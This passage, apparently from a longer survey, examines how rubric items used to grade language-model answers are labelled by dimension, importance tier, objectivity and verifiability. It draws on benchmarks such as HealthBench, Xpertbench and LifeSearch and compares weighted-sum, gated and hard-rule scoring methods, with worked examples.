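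Zhang and colleagues label each item as reasoning, content, expression, alignment or safety. These labels are separate from the five task types in their collection (chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, coding, and safety), although "safety" appears in both lists. Every item must be a yes-or-no question about one requirement. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts, keeping items on which they agreed and removing subjective or ambiguous ones. If the reviewer succeeded, an item about expression should be as easy to settle as one about content, and the label would be a poor guide to how checkable an item is.

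Zhang and colleagues created a scale, separate from the labels, to measure how tightly items constrain an answer. A language model rated each item from 1 to 5. An item gets a 1 if it is too vague or subjective for anyone to enforce consistently, a 3 if a grader can verify its meaning but many wordings would satisfy it, and a 5 if it fixes surface details such as word counts or exact phrases. The experts' 574 items averaged 3.26, and the 732 items written by models averaged 3.39. The model rated 12.8% of the models' items a 5, compared with 7.7% of the experts' items.

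This scale comes closer to measuring checkability than any of the five labels, but it measures something slightly different. A requirement to mention stomach bleeding in any words might get a 3, and one to use the exact phrase "stomach bleeding" would get a 5, but careful graders would rarely disagree about either. The difference between 1 and 3 affects agreement much more than that between 3 and 5.

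*Xpertbench* has the longest list of dimensions, with fifteen plus "Other", including accuracy, logical coherence, domain expertise, creativity and depth of analysis. It defines completeness by whether a proposed business or research process is whole and practical. A plan can therefore be complete even if it omits background information that a HealthBench physician would want in a reply to a patient. *Xpertbench* also labels each item as essential, important or optional and gives it between 1 and 10 points. The importance tag is independent of the topic tag, so an essential item can be about a profit margin or the plot of a play.

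The example rubrics in *Xpertbench* also use topic tags that are not among the fifteen listed, such as "Authenticity" and "Professionalism", and readers have to work out their meaning from the items. The tag "Completeness" covers both an item that requires a lesson plan to mention interactive software and one that requires a play's main characters to be three-dimensional. A grader can check the lesson plan by searching for a mention of software, but theater critics often disagree about whether a character is three-dimensional.

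*Xpertbench* requires its experts to word every item, regardless of its topic, so that a grader can mark it unambiguously true or false. For each task, the judge also sees one answer that experts have already graded, with their reasons for each verdict. This example could show the judge roughly how rounded a character has to be to satisfy an expert. It would also make verdicts more consistent, but it wouldn't make the criterion more precise, and another panel of experts might have set a different standard.

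### What a score by dimension shows

The main argument for dimension labels is that a total score doesn't show why a model lost points. Suppose two medical models each earn 60% of the points. One gets nearly all the accuracy points but leaves out many warnings, while the other covers everything but gets several doses wrong. Their developers have different problems to fix, and a hospital might reasonably consider the first model for drafting replies that a nurse will complete but reject the second. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that HealthBench's breakdown of error rates by theme was very informative. A breakdown by axis similarly shows which types of error a model makes.

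The labels also help people write rubric items. A writer who has to consider accuracy, completeness and communication in turn is less likely to produce a rubric that only tests facts. Tian and colleagues wanted their items to cover the steps leading to an answer as well as the answer itself, and separate labels for what a model saw and what it inferred make missing steps easier to notice. Labels are useful for this even when some items could reasonably have a different one.

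Inconsistent labels matter more when someone reads the scores as a profile of a model's weaknesses. In a molecular biology rubric from *Xpertbench*, three items reward nearly the same fact. The enzyme MboI cannot cut DNA from one strain of bacteria because the strain adds chemical marks where the enzyme would cut. One item is tagged "Information Processing" and another "Accuracy". A third, which requires a comparison with a strain that doesn't add the marks, is tagged "Professionalism". A model that doesn't know about the marks is likely to lose ten points under each tag, so one gap in its knowledge would look like three weaknesses.

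The case for treating "accuracy" as a sign that an item can be checked is strongest in subjects with many figures. *Xpertbench* has a rubric for comparing the American defense companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. All eight of its "Authenticity" items specify a number or name a division of either company. Its three "Depth" items require explanations or comparisons, such as relating a profitable division to the company's technology. Graders would probably disagree more about the depth items, so the tags in this rubric are a fair guide to which verdicts are firm.

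Even these numerical items have weaknesses that the tag doesn't show. One gives Lockheed Martin's ratio of new orders to sales as about 1.16, another gives Northrop Grumman's as about 1.14, and both allow a 2% margin. A grader who checked only the ratios would therefore pass an answer that swapped the two companies' figures. Both items also require the answer to use the correct order and revenue amounts but don't list them, so a careful grader would have to look them up in the annual reports.

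"Accuracy" is a reasonable label for faults such as a wrong dose, as distinct from a confusing sentence, but it doesn't show how a grader can detect the fault or whether another grader would reach the same verdict. Those depend on whether the item's author has supplied the correct fact, how precisely the item is worded, and how much the grader has to look up. Consistent with this, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that knowing an item's axis did not reduce the unexplained variation in physicians' verdicts.

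## Labels by importance: essential, important and optional

Labels such as "essential" and "optional" record how much an item matters rather than how a grader checks it, but rubric writers often put facts in the top tier and style in the bottom one. If they did this consistently, the tiers might separate verifiable facts from matters of judgment better than the labels "accuracy" and "communication" do.

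### How one prompt defines the tiers

Gunjal and colleagues' prompt for writing rubrics with a language model ties importance to content. They used the medical version to produce RaR-Medicine, a training set of 20,166 questions with rubrics written by GPT-4o.

| Tier | Definition in the prompt | Share of items | Training weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts or safety checks, without which the answer is invalid | 30.7% | 1.0 | 42.1% |
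| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 34.1% | 0.7 | 32.7% |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 22.1% | 0.3 | 9.1% |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes or omissions | 13.1% | 0.9 | 16.1% |

The last column shows the number of items in each tier multiplied by the tier's weight. In a companion collection of science questions, each tier's share of the items is within 2.5 percentage points of its share in medicine.

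Following the prompt, the rubric writer also gives each item a number: 5 for an essential item, 3 or 4 for an important one, 1 or 2 for an optional one, and −1 or −2 for a pitfall. For training with a weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these numbers with the weights in the table, choosing one for each tier by hand. Pitfalls, whose original numbers were among the smallest in magnitude, ended up weighing almost as much as essential items.

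The sign of the pitfall items changed too. In training, a pitfall describes something a good answer does, such as avoiding misinformation, and an answer that meets it earns the 0.9. But the prompt requires pitfalls to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". Anyone using a positive weight has to reverse items in that form first, or the judge will reward an answer for leaving something out.

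These definitions suggest that essential items are easier to check than optional ones. The rubric writer can copy critical facts from a reference answer into the items, so a grader only has to check whether those facts are present, while style usually calls for judgment. For example, one rubric in the science collection covers a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. One essential item requires the answer to identify ethanol, which a grader can check quickly. The optional item says that the answer may include further examples or a concise explanation of how the solvents act, so a grader has to decide whether one more example is enough and how short "concise" is.

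### Where importance and checkability come apart

The pattern is only a tendency, and the medical prompt contains exceptions. Three of the items below paraphrase or quote the prompt's examples. The essential item that is hard to check is invented, but it fits the prompt's definition of a safety check.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Identifies non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan for stones in the ureter | Recommends only treatments that are safe for this patient |
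| Optional | States "The final answer is (B)" | Remains concise and avoids unnecessary detail |

The prompt lists the sentence "The final answer is (B)" as an optional item, and again as an essential item for questions whose format requires such a conclusion. The grader's check is the same in both cases, and a program could do it. The prompt also gives a pitfall for answers that fail to identify (B) as correct, so a rubric with both the pitfall and the essential item could deduct points twice for one omission.

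The invented safety item is essential because a dangerous recommendation could harm the patient. To mark it, a grader must know the patient's other conditions and medicines, find out how each treatment interacts with them, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Two careful doctors could reach different verdicts, and labeling the item essential doesn't make them more likely to agree.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), which tests whether models recognize the real problem in a professional task, provides less artificial examples. In one of its 223 tasks, a manager needs a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who has driven colleagues away and who sued a former employer for wrongful termination. The rubric divides its items into mandatory, good-to-have and ideal tiers. The plan may later become evidence in court, so the mandatory items guard against subjective goals such as "demonstrate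 professionalism", among other things. A grader has to decide whether a goal such as "responds promptly to colleagues" is subjective. The ideal tier, for work at the level of an experienced practitioner, covers explicit triggers at 30, 60 and 90 days, which a grader can find by searching for the numbers.

Maloo also deliberately puts easy and difficult checks in the same tier. In each task, one mandatory item bundles the simple checks, such as whether the answer reports figures given in the documents. The other mandatory items mostly concern what those facts imply. Of the 1,131 mandatory items, 28% check whether the answer avoids a particular trap and 15% require it to explain why something happens. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "mandatory" whether an item checks for a copied figure or a theory about someone's motives.

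An item's tier shows how much a wrong verdict affects the score. In a weighted sum, an error on one item moves the score by that item's share of the total weight. An additional grader's time is therefore better spent on an essential item that is hard to check than on an optional item that is equally hard. Identifying these items requires separate labels for importance and checkability.

### What happens when an answer misses an essential item

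In an invented example, a parent writes that a two-year-old has just swallowed a button battery. The rubric has one essential item, two important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and uses the training weights from Gunjal and colleagues. A long answer is informative but suggests seeing the family doctor in the morning. A short answer only tells the parent to go to the emergency department now and not to make the child vomit.

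| Item | Tier | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the child to an emergency department at once | Essential | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains that the battery can burn the esophagus within two hours | Important | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Advises bringing the packaging, which identifies the battery | Important | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Advises storing spare batteries out of reach | Optional | 0.3 | met | not met |
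| Avoids advising the parent to make the child vomit | Pitfall | 0.9 | met | met |
| Score | | | 2.6 ÷ 3.6 = 0.72 | 1.9 ÷ 3.6 = 0.53 |

The long answer is invalid by the prompt's definition, yet it scores higher. The short answer would win only if the essential item weighed more than 1.7, the combined weight of the three items the short answer misses. If the rubric had more items labeled important or optional, the essential item would need an even larger weight. A weighted sum with fixed weights therefore can't guarantee that a valid answer outscores one that misses an essential item.

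Maloo enforces the promise with a gate. If an answer fails any mandatory item, it scores zero. Otherwise, with *g* as the share of good-to-have items it meets and *i* as the share of ideal items,

score = 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*

The gate is there because some failures ruin the whole piece of work. A single goal based on colleagues' feedback could give the engineer's lawyer an argument, however good the rest of the plan is, so partial credit would overstate the plan's value. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models tested, passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the items in the other two tiers, so a weighted sum would have given many of them respectable scores.

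The gate makes the result depend heavily on items that may be hard to check. Suppose an answer meets five mandatory items, and the judge marks each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The judge will give the answer a zero in about 23% of cases. Maloo reduces this risk by telling the judge to pass an answer that addresses the substance of an item, even imperfectly. But a lenient judge also passes more answers that don't address the substance, and either kind of error affects the entire score.

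### Hard rules and principles

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, rank answers by their most binding requirements without giving a zero to every answer that misses one. Their system, ReVeR, labels each item as a hard rule or a principle. A hard rule is an explicit, non-negotiable requirement whose violation makes an answer unacceptable, and the judge marks it 0 or 1. A principle is a quality that an answer can have to a greater or lesser degree, and the judge scores it from 0 to 100. If *h* stands for the mark on a hard rule, *p* for the score on a principle, and *n* for the number of principles,

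S = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) + (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ (101 × n)

The principles together can add at most 100/101, slightly less than one hard rule adds, so an answer that meets more hard rules always ranks higher. The principles only affect the order of answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

The table below shows how the battery answers score under the three methods. The essential item and the pitfall count as mandatory items or hard rules, and a principle scores 100 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The scales differ, so only the order within each row matters.

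| Scoring method | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gate, Maloo | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hard rules first, Liu and Wang | 1.99 | 2.00 |

ReVeR might not label the emergency item a hard rule, though. Under its prompt, importance alone does not make an item a hard rule, and safety is among the qualities that belong under principles. The parent also never explicitly asked where to go. However, the prompt allows a hard rule for basic correctness when a false statement would invalidate the whole answer, and the claim that the child can wait until morning is dangerously false.

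The difference matters most when the user also sets a minor explicit condition. If the parent had asked for no more than 40 words, that limit would be a hard rule. If the emergency item were only a principle, a 45-word answer advising the parent to take the child to hospital would rank below a 30-word answer without that advice, provided both met the other hard rules. If the emergency item were also a hard rule, missing it would lower the score by the same amount as exceeding the word limit. The "hard rule" label therefore marks how binding a requirement is, which overlaps with importance but isn't the same.

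Liu and Wang state that the type is also independent of how a judge checks the item. Both hard rules and principles can be mechanical or semantic, where semantic means that the judge has to reason about the item. The judge decides during grading which items to check by running a program, and it ran one for 58.9% of the answers in Liu and Wang's training data.

One of their examples has four hard rules that require three different kinds of check. A user asks for a college with open enrollment and regional accreditation, forbids the words "DuPage" and "Dade", and wants the letter *p* to appear at least 15 times.

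| Hard rule | Checking task | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific college that meets both conditions | Reading the answer, plus a truth check on the college | 0 | 0 |
| Contains neither forbidden word | Mechanical | 1 | 1 |
| Contains the letter *p* at least 15 times | Mechanical | 1 (16 times) | 0 (13 times) |
| Makes only accurate claims about the college's enrollment and accreditation | Truth check | 1 | 1 |

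A gets 10 points on the single principle and B gets none, so the totals are 3.10 for A and 2.00 for B. Neither answer names a college, so both meet the fourth rule only because they make no claims that could be false. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose A in all six runs. A judge from another system had almost the same rule about the letter *p* but no program. It chose B every time, and in one comparison it wrote that only B had enough *p*s.

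How hard an essential requirement is to check also depends on what the rubric writer is given. In Gunjal and colleagues' method, the writer can copy facts from a reference answer. ReVeR's writer is given only the user's request, and its prompt forbids inventing facts that an answer must contain. Its rubrics therefore tend to require accurate claims without specifying the facts, as in the fourth rule above, and the judge has to find out what is accurate. Both methods can put a fact in the top class, but Gunjal and colleagues' method usually produces a presence check, whereas ReVeR usually produces a truth check.

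Liu and Wang's results for ReVeR don't establish that hard rules are easier to judge than principles, although it did better on pairs of answers that hard rules decided. They tested it on the expert-labeled pairs in RubricBench. On the instruction-following prompts, one version chose the experts' preferred answer in 77.1% of the pairs that hard rules decided and 46.5% of those that principles decided. On chat prompts, the figures were 58.5% and 49.5%. But principles decide a pair only when the two answers meet the same number of hard rules, and such pairs are probably closer to begin with. The figures also measure whether the final choice matched the experts', not whether another grader would have given the same marks on each item.

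The balance between hard rules and principles can shift for reasons unrelated to the task. Liu and Wang trained their rubric writer further, rewarding it only when its rubric ranked the preferred answer strictly higher. A principle scored from 0 to 100 breaks ties that yes-or-no marks leave in place. The share of hard rules fell from 48.2% to 37.8% on chat prompts and from 66.1% to 52.5% on instruction-following prompts. Some of the expert requirements that dropped out were easy for almost anyone to check, such as writing entirely in Spanish, while the new principles named general qualities such as accuracy. The system's overall accuracy in choosing answers barely changed, so a developer who tracked only that figure would not have noticed that the rubrics had become vaguer.

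### What importance labels add to training

Gunjal and colleagues tested the value of their tiers by removing parts of the rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. Another model, o3-mini, wrote the rubrics with access to reference answers.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All items, with labels | 37.2% |
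| All items, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfall items | 37.2% |
| Essential items only | 34.9% |

The model trained without labels scored 1.6 points higher than the one trained with them. Gunjal and colleagues treat this difference as minimal, which seems right. They also report 35.9% for a model that appears to have been trained with nearly the same recipe as the full-rubric model, and those two scores differ by 1.3 points. The 1.6-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the labels did any harm.

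The labels could also be redundant in this experiment even if they are useful in general. A judge that reads a whole rubric can often infer that a drug dose matters more than an extra example. Some of the published items also use "must" if they are essential and "may" if they are optional. Removing the word "essential" would leave these clues in place.

The lower score for essential items alone is similarly ambiguous. Gunjal and colleagues attribute it to the narrower range of criteria, which gives the model less to learn from. But only about three in ten items in their medical collection are essential, so keeping just those also makes the rubrics much shorter. A comparison with an equal number of items drawn at random from all tiers would help separate the effect of tier from the effect of length. HealthBench also awards points for communication and completeness, which training only on critical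 facts does less to encourage.

The experiment shows that one small model, trained with one judge, didn't need importance labels on one medical test. It doesn't show that the result would hold for larger models or other subjects, or that the labels ranked the items correctly. It also didn't test checkability, since nobody compared how reliably the judge marked the items in each tier.

### Estimating weights instead of assigning tiers

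*Not All Criteria Matter* investigates whether a language model can estimate the importance of rubric items more finely than three or four tiers allow. Weighting all items equally can rank a worse answer above a better one. In one illustration, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, three overlapping items reward the same recommendation, so an answer that makes that recommendation outranks a more informative one.

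The method in *Not All Criteria Matter* asks a language model to compare two items at a time and say which matters more for the prompt. It asks about each pair twice, with the items in reverse order the second time, and accepts a preference only if both replies agree. For items *i* and *j*, it then records a ratio:

- a fixed number α, greater than 1, if *i* matters more
- 1/α if *j* matters more
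- 1 if they matter equally or the two replies conflict

These ratios form a square matrix **A**. The weights **w** are positive numbers that sum to 1 and satisfy **Aw** = λ**w**, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Multiplying each ratio in an item's row by the weight of the item it is compared with, then adding the results, gives λ times the item's own weight. An item therefore has a larger weight when its ratios to other items are high, especially its ratios to items with large weights.

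Suppose α is 3 and the model ranks three of the battery items in this order: go to the emergency department, explain the burns, store spare batteries safely. The matrix is

| | Emergency | Burns | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Burns | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Storage | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

and the weights come out at about 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. The ratios don't fit together perfectly. If the first item counts three times as much as the second, and the second three times as much as the third, the first ought to count nine times as much as the third, but the table says three. This is harmless because the order survives. A cycle, in which each item beats the next and the last beats the first, is a real contradiction. For *K* items, λ equals *K* when all the ratios fit together and is larger when they don't. If λ is too far above *K*, the model repeats the comparisons with its earlier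 replies and reasons in view, and the method keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

*Not All Criteria Matter* compares this method with simpler ones on six collections of paired answers. All the methods use the same items and the same judge's verdicts, and differ only in their weights. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher weighted score. The tiers follow the approach of Gunjal and colleagues.

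| Test | Equal weights | Numbers assigned directly | Tiers | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench (difficult chat) | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 76.2 |

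Tiers beat equal weights on every test, though on JudgeBench by only 0.1 points. They also beat directly assigned numbers on five of the six tests, which supports using a few broad classes when a model assigns importance in one step. Pairwise comparisons score 0.2 to 2.0 points higher than tiers. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each test. Pairwise comparisons also take much more computation, since a rubric of ten items needs 90 of them, and more if the model has to repeat any.

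Another method in the comparison ignores importance and gives less weight to items whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together. On average, it did about as well as the importance tiers. Some of the benefit of weighting may therefore come from not counting the same quality twice. Importance labels don't prevent this double counting, because several overlapping items can all deserve the label "essential".

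In training, estimated weights did better than equal ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general instructions, a model with 7 billion parameters had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.1% before training. Training with equal weights raised it to 33.8%, and training with weights estimated from pairwise comparisons raised it to 37.7%. Gunjal and colleagues used different models, prompts and tests, so their result without labels doesn't contradict this one. Also, if their judge gave a single grade for the whole rubric, it could still have given some items more weight than others, which a sum with equal weights can't do.

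Better weights don't make the verdicts more certain. The weighting model is given the prompt and the items, and it only compares two items by importance. It could reasonably rank "recommends only treatments that are safe for this patient" above every other item in a medical rubric, and the least certain verdict would then have the largest effect on the score. *Not All Criteria Matter* also warns that in fields such as healthcare the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance, and proposes that experts supply some of the comparisons.

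## Labels that state whether an item is objective

Some papers label each item as objective or subjective, or as verifiable or fuzzy. The same record often also labels the item as explicit or implicit, which shows whether the user asked for what it requires, not how a grader can check it.

### Objective and subjective

Wang and colleagues' *LifeSearch*, Tencent's test of research assistants, uses the most detailed scheme. Experts wrote 4,014 items for its 203 tasks, about 20 per task, and gave each item a type. Objective items concern "verifiable facts or requirements", such as a price, and subjective items concern "judgments involving subjective preferences", such as a preference about style.

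*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a test of models as science and mathematics tutors, also labels its 15,220 items objective or subjective. An item is objective if it applies an objective standard, such as whether a step in a solution is correct, and subjective if it applies a more subjective one, such as whether the tone is appropriate. These definitions are nearly circular, so the distinction is clear mainly from the examples. Most of the items are both objective and explicit.

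Both definitions handle the clear cases, but neither clearly covers skilled judgment. Suppose a student is stuck halfway through a calculus problem and asks for a hint. "Does not state the final answer" is objective, and "sounds encouraging" is subjective. "Gives just enough help for the next step" takes judgment, but experienced tutors might largely agree about it, so it isn't purely a matter of taste. Some annotators would probably call it objective because some hints really are better than others, and some would call it subjective because no procedure settles whether a hint meets it.

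An objective-or-subjective tag can separate items that belong to the same quality dimension. Srinivasa and colleagues, who use such tags, also sort their items into eight dimensions, one of which is "style and tone". They mention headings and bullet points under style, and a grader can see at a glance whether an answer has those, but deciding whether its tone suits a frustrated student takes judgment.

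### What "objective" leaves out

Wang and colleagues publish five items with their labels. The first two come from a task about the population of Kunshan, a Chinese city. The other three come from a task in which a user wants to compare two American universities by tuition fees and the test scores of admitted students. The wording here is shortened.

| Item | Type | Necessity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
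| Defines residents as people who have lived in the city for at least half a year, or who are registered there and have not been away that long | Objective | Explicit | Must have |
| Names the source of each figure, with a web address | Objective | Implicit | Nice to have |
| Prefers official data, and marks figures from two named websites as "backup" | Objective | Explicit | Must have |
| Calculates the midpoint of the SAT scores as the average of the 25th and 75th percentiles, and states this rule | Objective | Implicit | Must have |
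| Presents the figures in a table with one row per school | Objective | Implicit | Nice to have |

All five are objective, but they are not equally easy to check. Checking the item about the table is almost mechanical. For the definition of a resident, the judge only has to check whether the definition appears, because the item supplies it. The item about backup data is harder, since it allows the two websites only where official figures are missing. Wang and colleagues want every item to be gradable without further web browsing, so the judge can see whether a figure is marked "backup" but may have no way to tell whether an official figure existed. The label is still right in the sense that there is a fact about whether one existed.

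An author can also make an item objective by setting a limit the user did not specify. The guidelines for *LifeSearch* call for an accepted range, such as 80 to 120 words, when a user asks for about 100. Every grader will then fail an answer of 79 words, although nothing in the request makes 79 worse than 80. The guidelines also call for naming something specific, such as the difference between monthly and annual billing, instead of using vague wording such as "be accurate and detailed."

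Wording affects agreement even when the subject of an item stays the same. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ResearchRubrics* with their 2,593 items for grading systems that search the web and write reports. They measured agreement between a judge's verdicts and those of experts using macro F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. On reports from Google's system, adding short examples to the items raised agreement from 0.733 to 0.760. When a language model rewrote the items with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement fell to 0.564. Reports from two other systems showed the same pattern.

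Part of that fall may have come from changes in meaning, so that the judge was no longer checking exactly what the experts had checked. But an item about the side effects of a drug would probably be labeled "objective" in all three versions. The label describes the kind of requirement, but agreement also depends on how the requirement is worded.

The obvious way to test the label is to check whether graders agree more often on objective items than on subjective ones. Wang and colleagues had two or three experts mark 402 items independently, and the experts initially disagreed on 65. Srinivasa and colleagues collected three expert marks on each of 2,475 items and found a mean agreement of 0.75. Both figures combine all types of item, so they don't test the label. Some of the 65 disputed items were probably objective, though, because the *LifeSearch* guidelines tell authors to prefer objective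 items.

### Four fields for each item

Besides the type, each item in *LifeSearch* has three fields. Necessity shows whether the user stated the requirement (explicit) or the task reasonably implies it (implicit). Priority is "must have" or "nice to have". Weight is the item's relative importance within its task, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The five items in the table show why these fields are useful. They share a type but have three different combinations of necessity and priority. If a system fails the item about the SAT midpoint, its developer learns that the system missed something important that the user hadn't spelled out. From the type alone, the developer would learn only that the failure wasn't a matter of taste.

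The weight makes finer distinctions than the priority label, since two must-have items can have weights of 1.0 and 0.6. Sharma and colleagues instead give each item a weight from −5 to 5 and treat it as mandatory if the weight is at least 4 or at most −4, so their mandatory label adds no information beyond the weight. Separate fields hold more information, but they can conflict. In *LifeSearch*, an annotator could give a nice-to-have item more weight than a must-have item, and the score would be based on the weight.

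Separate fields for type and priority also let a developer find the items that are both important and subjective. Wang and colleagues try to keep this group small by instructing rubric authors, in their guidelines, to prefer objective items and to reserve unavoidable subjective preferences for optional aspects of the task. This is sensible for a report on university fees, because the user mainly needs the right figures and a grader's taste shouldn't decide the result.

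The same rule would suit other requests badly. If someone asks for a eulogy and adds "make it moving", the most important quality is subjective. An author following the rule would have to treat that quality as optional or replace it with something easier to check, such as whether the eulogy includes a personal anecdote. The rule also links the two labels. If must-have items in *LifeSearch* are more often objective than the rest, that partly reflects the instructions to authors, so it would be weak evidence that important requirements are naturally easier to check.

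The judge sees each item's type, necessity and priority, but not its weight. The labels don't change the rule for passing, which is that the answer must contain content that clearly covers what the item requires. This rule works well for the SAT midpoint, but it gives the judge little help in deciding whether a speech is moving enough. The labels might still influence the verdicts, since a judge could be more lenient with an item that the prompt describes as a bonus.

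### Verifiable and fuzzy

In Yu and colleagues' rubrics for image questions, a program grades the items tagged verifiable and the judge grades those tagged fuzzy. The record of a verifiable item contains the program's name and the target, while the record of a fuzzy item contains a reference text for the judge to compare with the answer.

The programs allow some variation in the answers. The program for mathematical expressions accepts 2/3 when the target is 4/6 because the two are equal. Another program compares rectangles that mark an object's location in an image. In one example, the target has corners at (531, 118) and (892, 435), and the answer has corners at (529, 119) and (890, 433). The program divides the area the rectangles share by the total area they cover, which gives about 0.98. An answer can therefore earn partial credit on a verifiable item, but the program always gives the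 same score for the same values.

Yu and colleagues' rule against disguised judgments keeps the tag accurate. Their example is an item that requires the answer to state correctly that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. If a rubric writer assigned this item to the expression program with "true" as the target, the language model that extracts values from the answer would make the only difficult decision, and the program would just check whether the extracted value was "true".

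If the answer mentions "a man in a crimson cap beside the bike", the model has to decide whether that is close enough, just as it would without the program. Hiding the target from the model would not help much either, because the target of such an item would almost always be "true". The item would also no longer allow half credit, which a judge could give to an answer that gets the hat right but the position wrong.

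To prevent this, Yu and colleagues restrict the expression program to raw values that appear in the answer, such as option letters, numbers and formulas. They also show the rubric writer only the programs that suit the current kind of task. The red hat item is therefore fuzzy.

An item tagged "fuzzy" can still be objective. The instructions for rubric writers require every item, whatever its tag, to rest on facts in the image or on logic and to avoid subjective uncertainty. A fuzzy item can have a single correct answer that is hard for a program to recognize. For example, the text program handles words that an answer copies from an image, but not questions about what the image shows. An item requiring the answer to identify the bird in a photograph as a heron would therefore go to the judge, even though anyone with the reference could mark it.

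Of the 58,224 items that Yu and colleagues used to train their judge, 61.1% were verifiable. A reader who took "fuzzy" to mean "subjective" would conclude that the other 38.9% were matters of taste. But the verifiable share depends on which programs are available to check the items. Adding a program that matches species names, including common synonyms, could make the heron item verifiable without changing the question, the answer or the facts.

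Some evidence indicates that the tag tracks how reliably a model can mark an item. Before training, the judge extracted the right value for 91.5% of verifiable items and gave the right credit for 77.0% of fuzzy ones. After training, the figures were 96.3% and 93.1%. The gap shrank from 14.5 to 3.2 percentage points, which suggests that much of it came from the judge's lack of skill rather than anything permanent about fuzzy items.

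These figures have two weaknesses as a test of checkability. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because extracting a value is a different task from choosing between full, half and no credit. The correct marks also came from combining the verdicts of several stronger models, so the figures measure how closely the judge matched those models. Human experts might disagree more, or less, about the fuzzy items.

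### Explicit and implicit

Whether a user states a requirement doesn't determine whether it is easy to check or a matter of taste. For example, a user might ask for a walking tour for elderly visitors that ends at the war memorial, and for a short, moving speech for the guide to read there.

| | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The tour ends at the war memorial | The speech is moving |
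| Implicit | The tour includes at least two rest breaks | The pace is comfortable for elderly visitors |

The rest-break example comes from Zhang and colleagues, who treat a requirement as implicit if it is a core condition that someone has to infer from the request. Their other example is a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents, which implies that the answer should avoid jargon. That requirement is as implicit as the rest breaks but, like other items about jargon, harder to check.

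The two pairs of labels mark different kinds of doubt. If graders disagree about whether the speech is moving, the verdict is in doubt. The item about two rest breaks has a clear verdict, but someone could question whether it belongs in the rubric. A group of fit 70-year-olds on a one-hour route might not want any breaks.

Tutoring has similar cases. A request for a hint implies that the tutor shouldn't give away the solution, and Srinivasa and colleagues describe an item with a weight of −5 that penalizes an answer for doing so. A grader who has the solution can quickly check whether the answer reveals it, even if no one told the tutor to withhold it.

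Deciding whether a requirement is explicit can itself take judgment. In the university task from Wang and colleagues, the user asked for the SAT midpoint and wanted the key figures "aligned for each school". The items about how to calculate the midpoint and about using a table are both labeled implicit, which is defensible because the user specified neither a formula nor a table. But another annotator could reasonably read "aligned for each school" as a request for a table with one row per school.

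Sharma and colleagues instead make "explicit requirements" and "implicit requirements" two of their six quality dimensions, alongside synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. These categories overlap. An instruction to leave out a certain topic is explicit, but they put their example of one under instruction following. An item about avoiding jargon for one's grandparents would fit both implicit requirements and communication quality. With a separate field for necessity, a rubric author wouldn't have to choose between such categories.

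The distinction still helps show what systems miss. Sharma and colleagues tested three research systems and found that implicit requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures. Most of the implicit-requirement failures were on optional items, which suggests that the systems usually covered the basics but left out things a well-informed reader would expect. Such omissions can be easy to detect. In one of their examples, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs, which a grader can check by reading the answer.

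## Whether the labels predict disagreement between graders

*PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, requires its rubric items to be objective, meaning that a majority of readers should agree on whether an answer meets them. If labels such as "objective" reflect whether an item can be checked, people who label the same items independently should usually choose the same label, and graders should disagree less often on items labeled factual or objective than on others.

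Borgohain and Mariathas come closest to testing both. They analyzed a part of HealthBench in which physicians marked models' answers themselves. The 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians marked the criterion met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The data cover only 34 criteria, each used in many conversations, whereas most HealthBench criteria belong to a single prompt.

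### Agreement on the labels

HealthBench doesn't label its criteria as factual or not, so Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models do it. The 34 criteria have 30 different wordings, which contain 74 requirements in all. The models labeled each requirement as factual, procedural or normative, where "normative" roughly means that it calls for an evaluation.

The models' labels matched 80% of the time. That sounds high, but labelers who put nearly everything in one class will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this. If P₀ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

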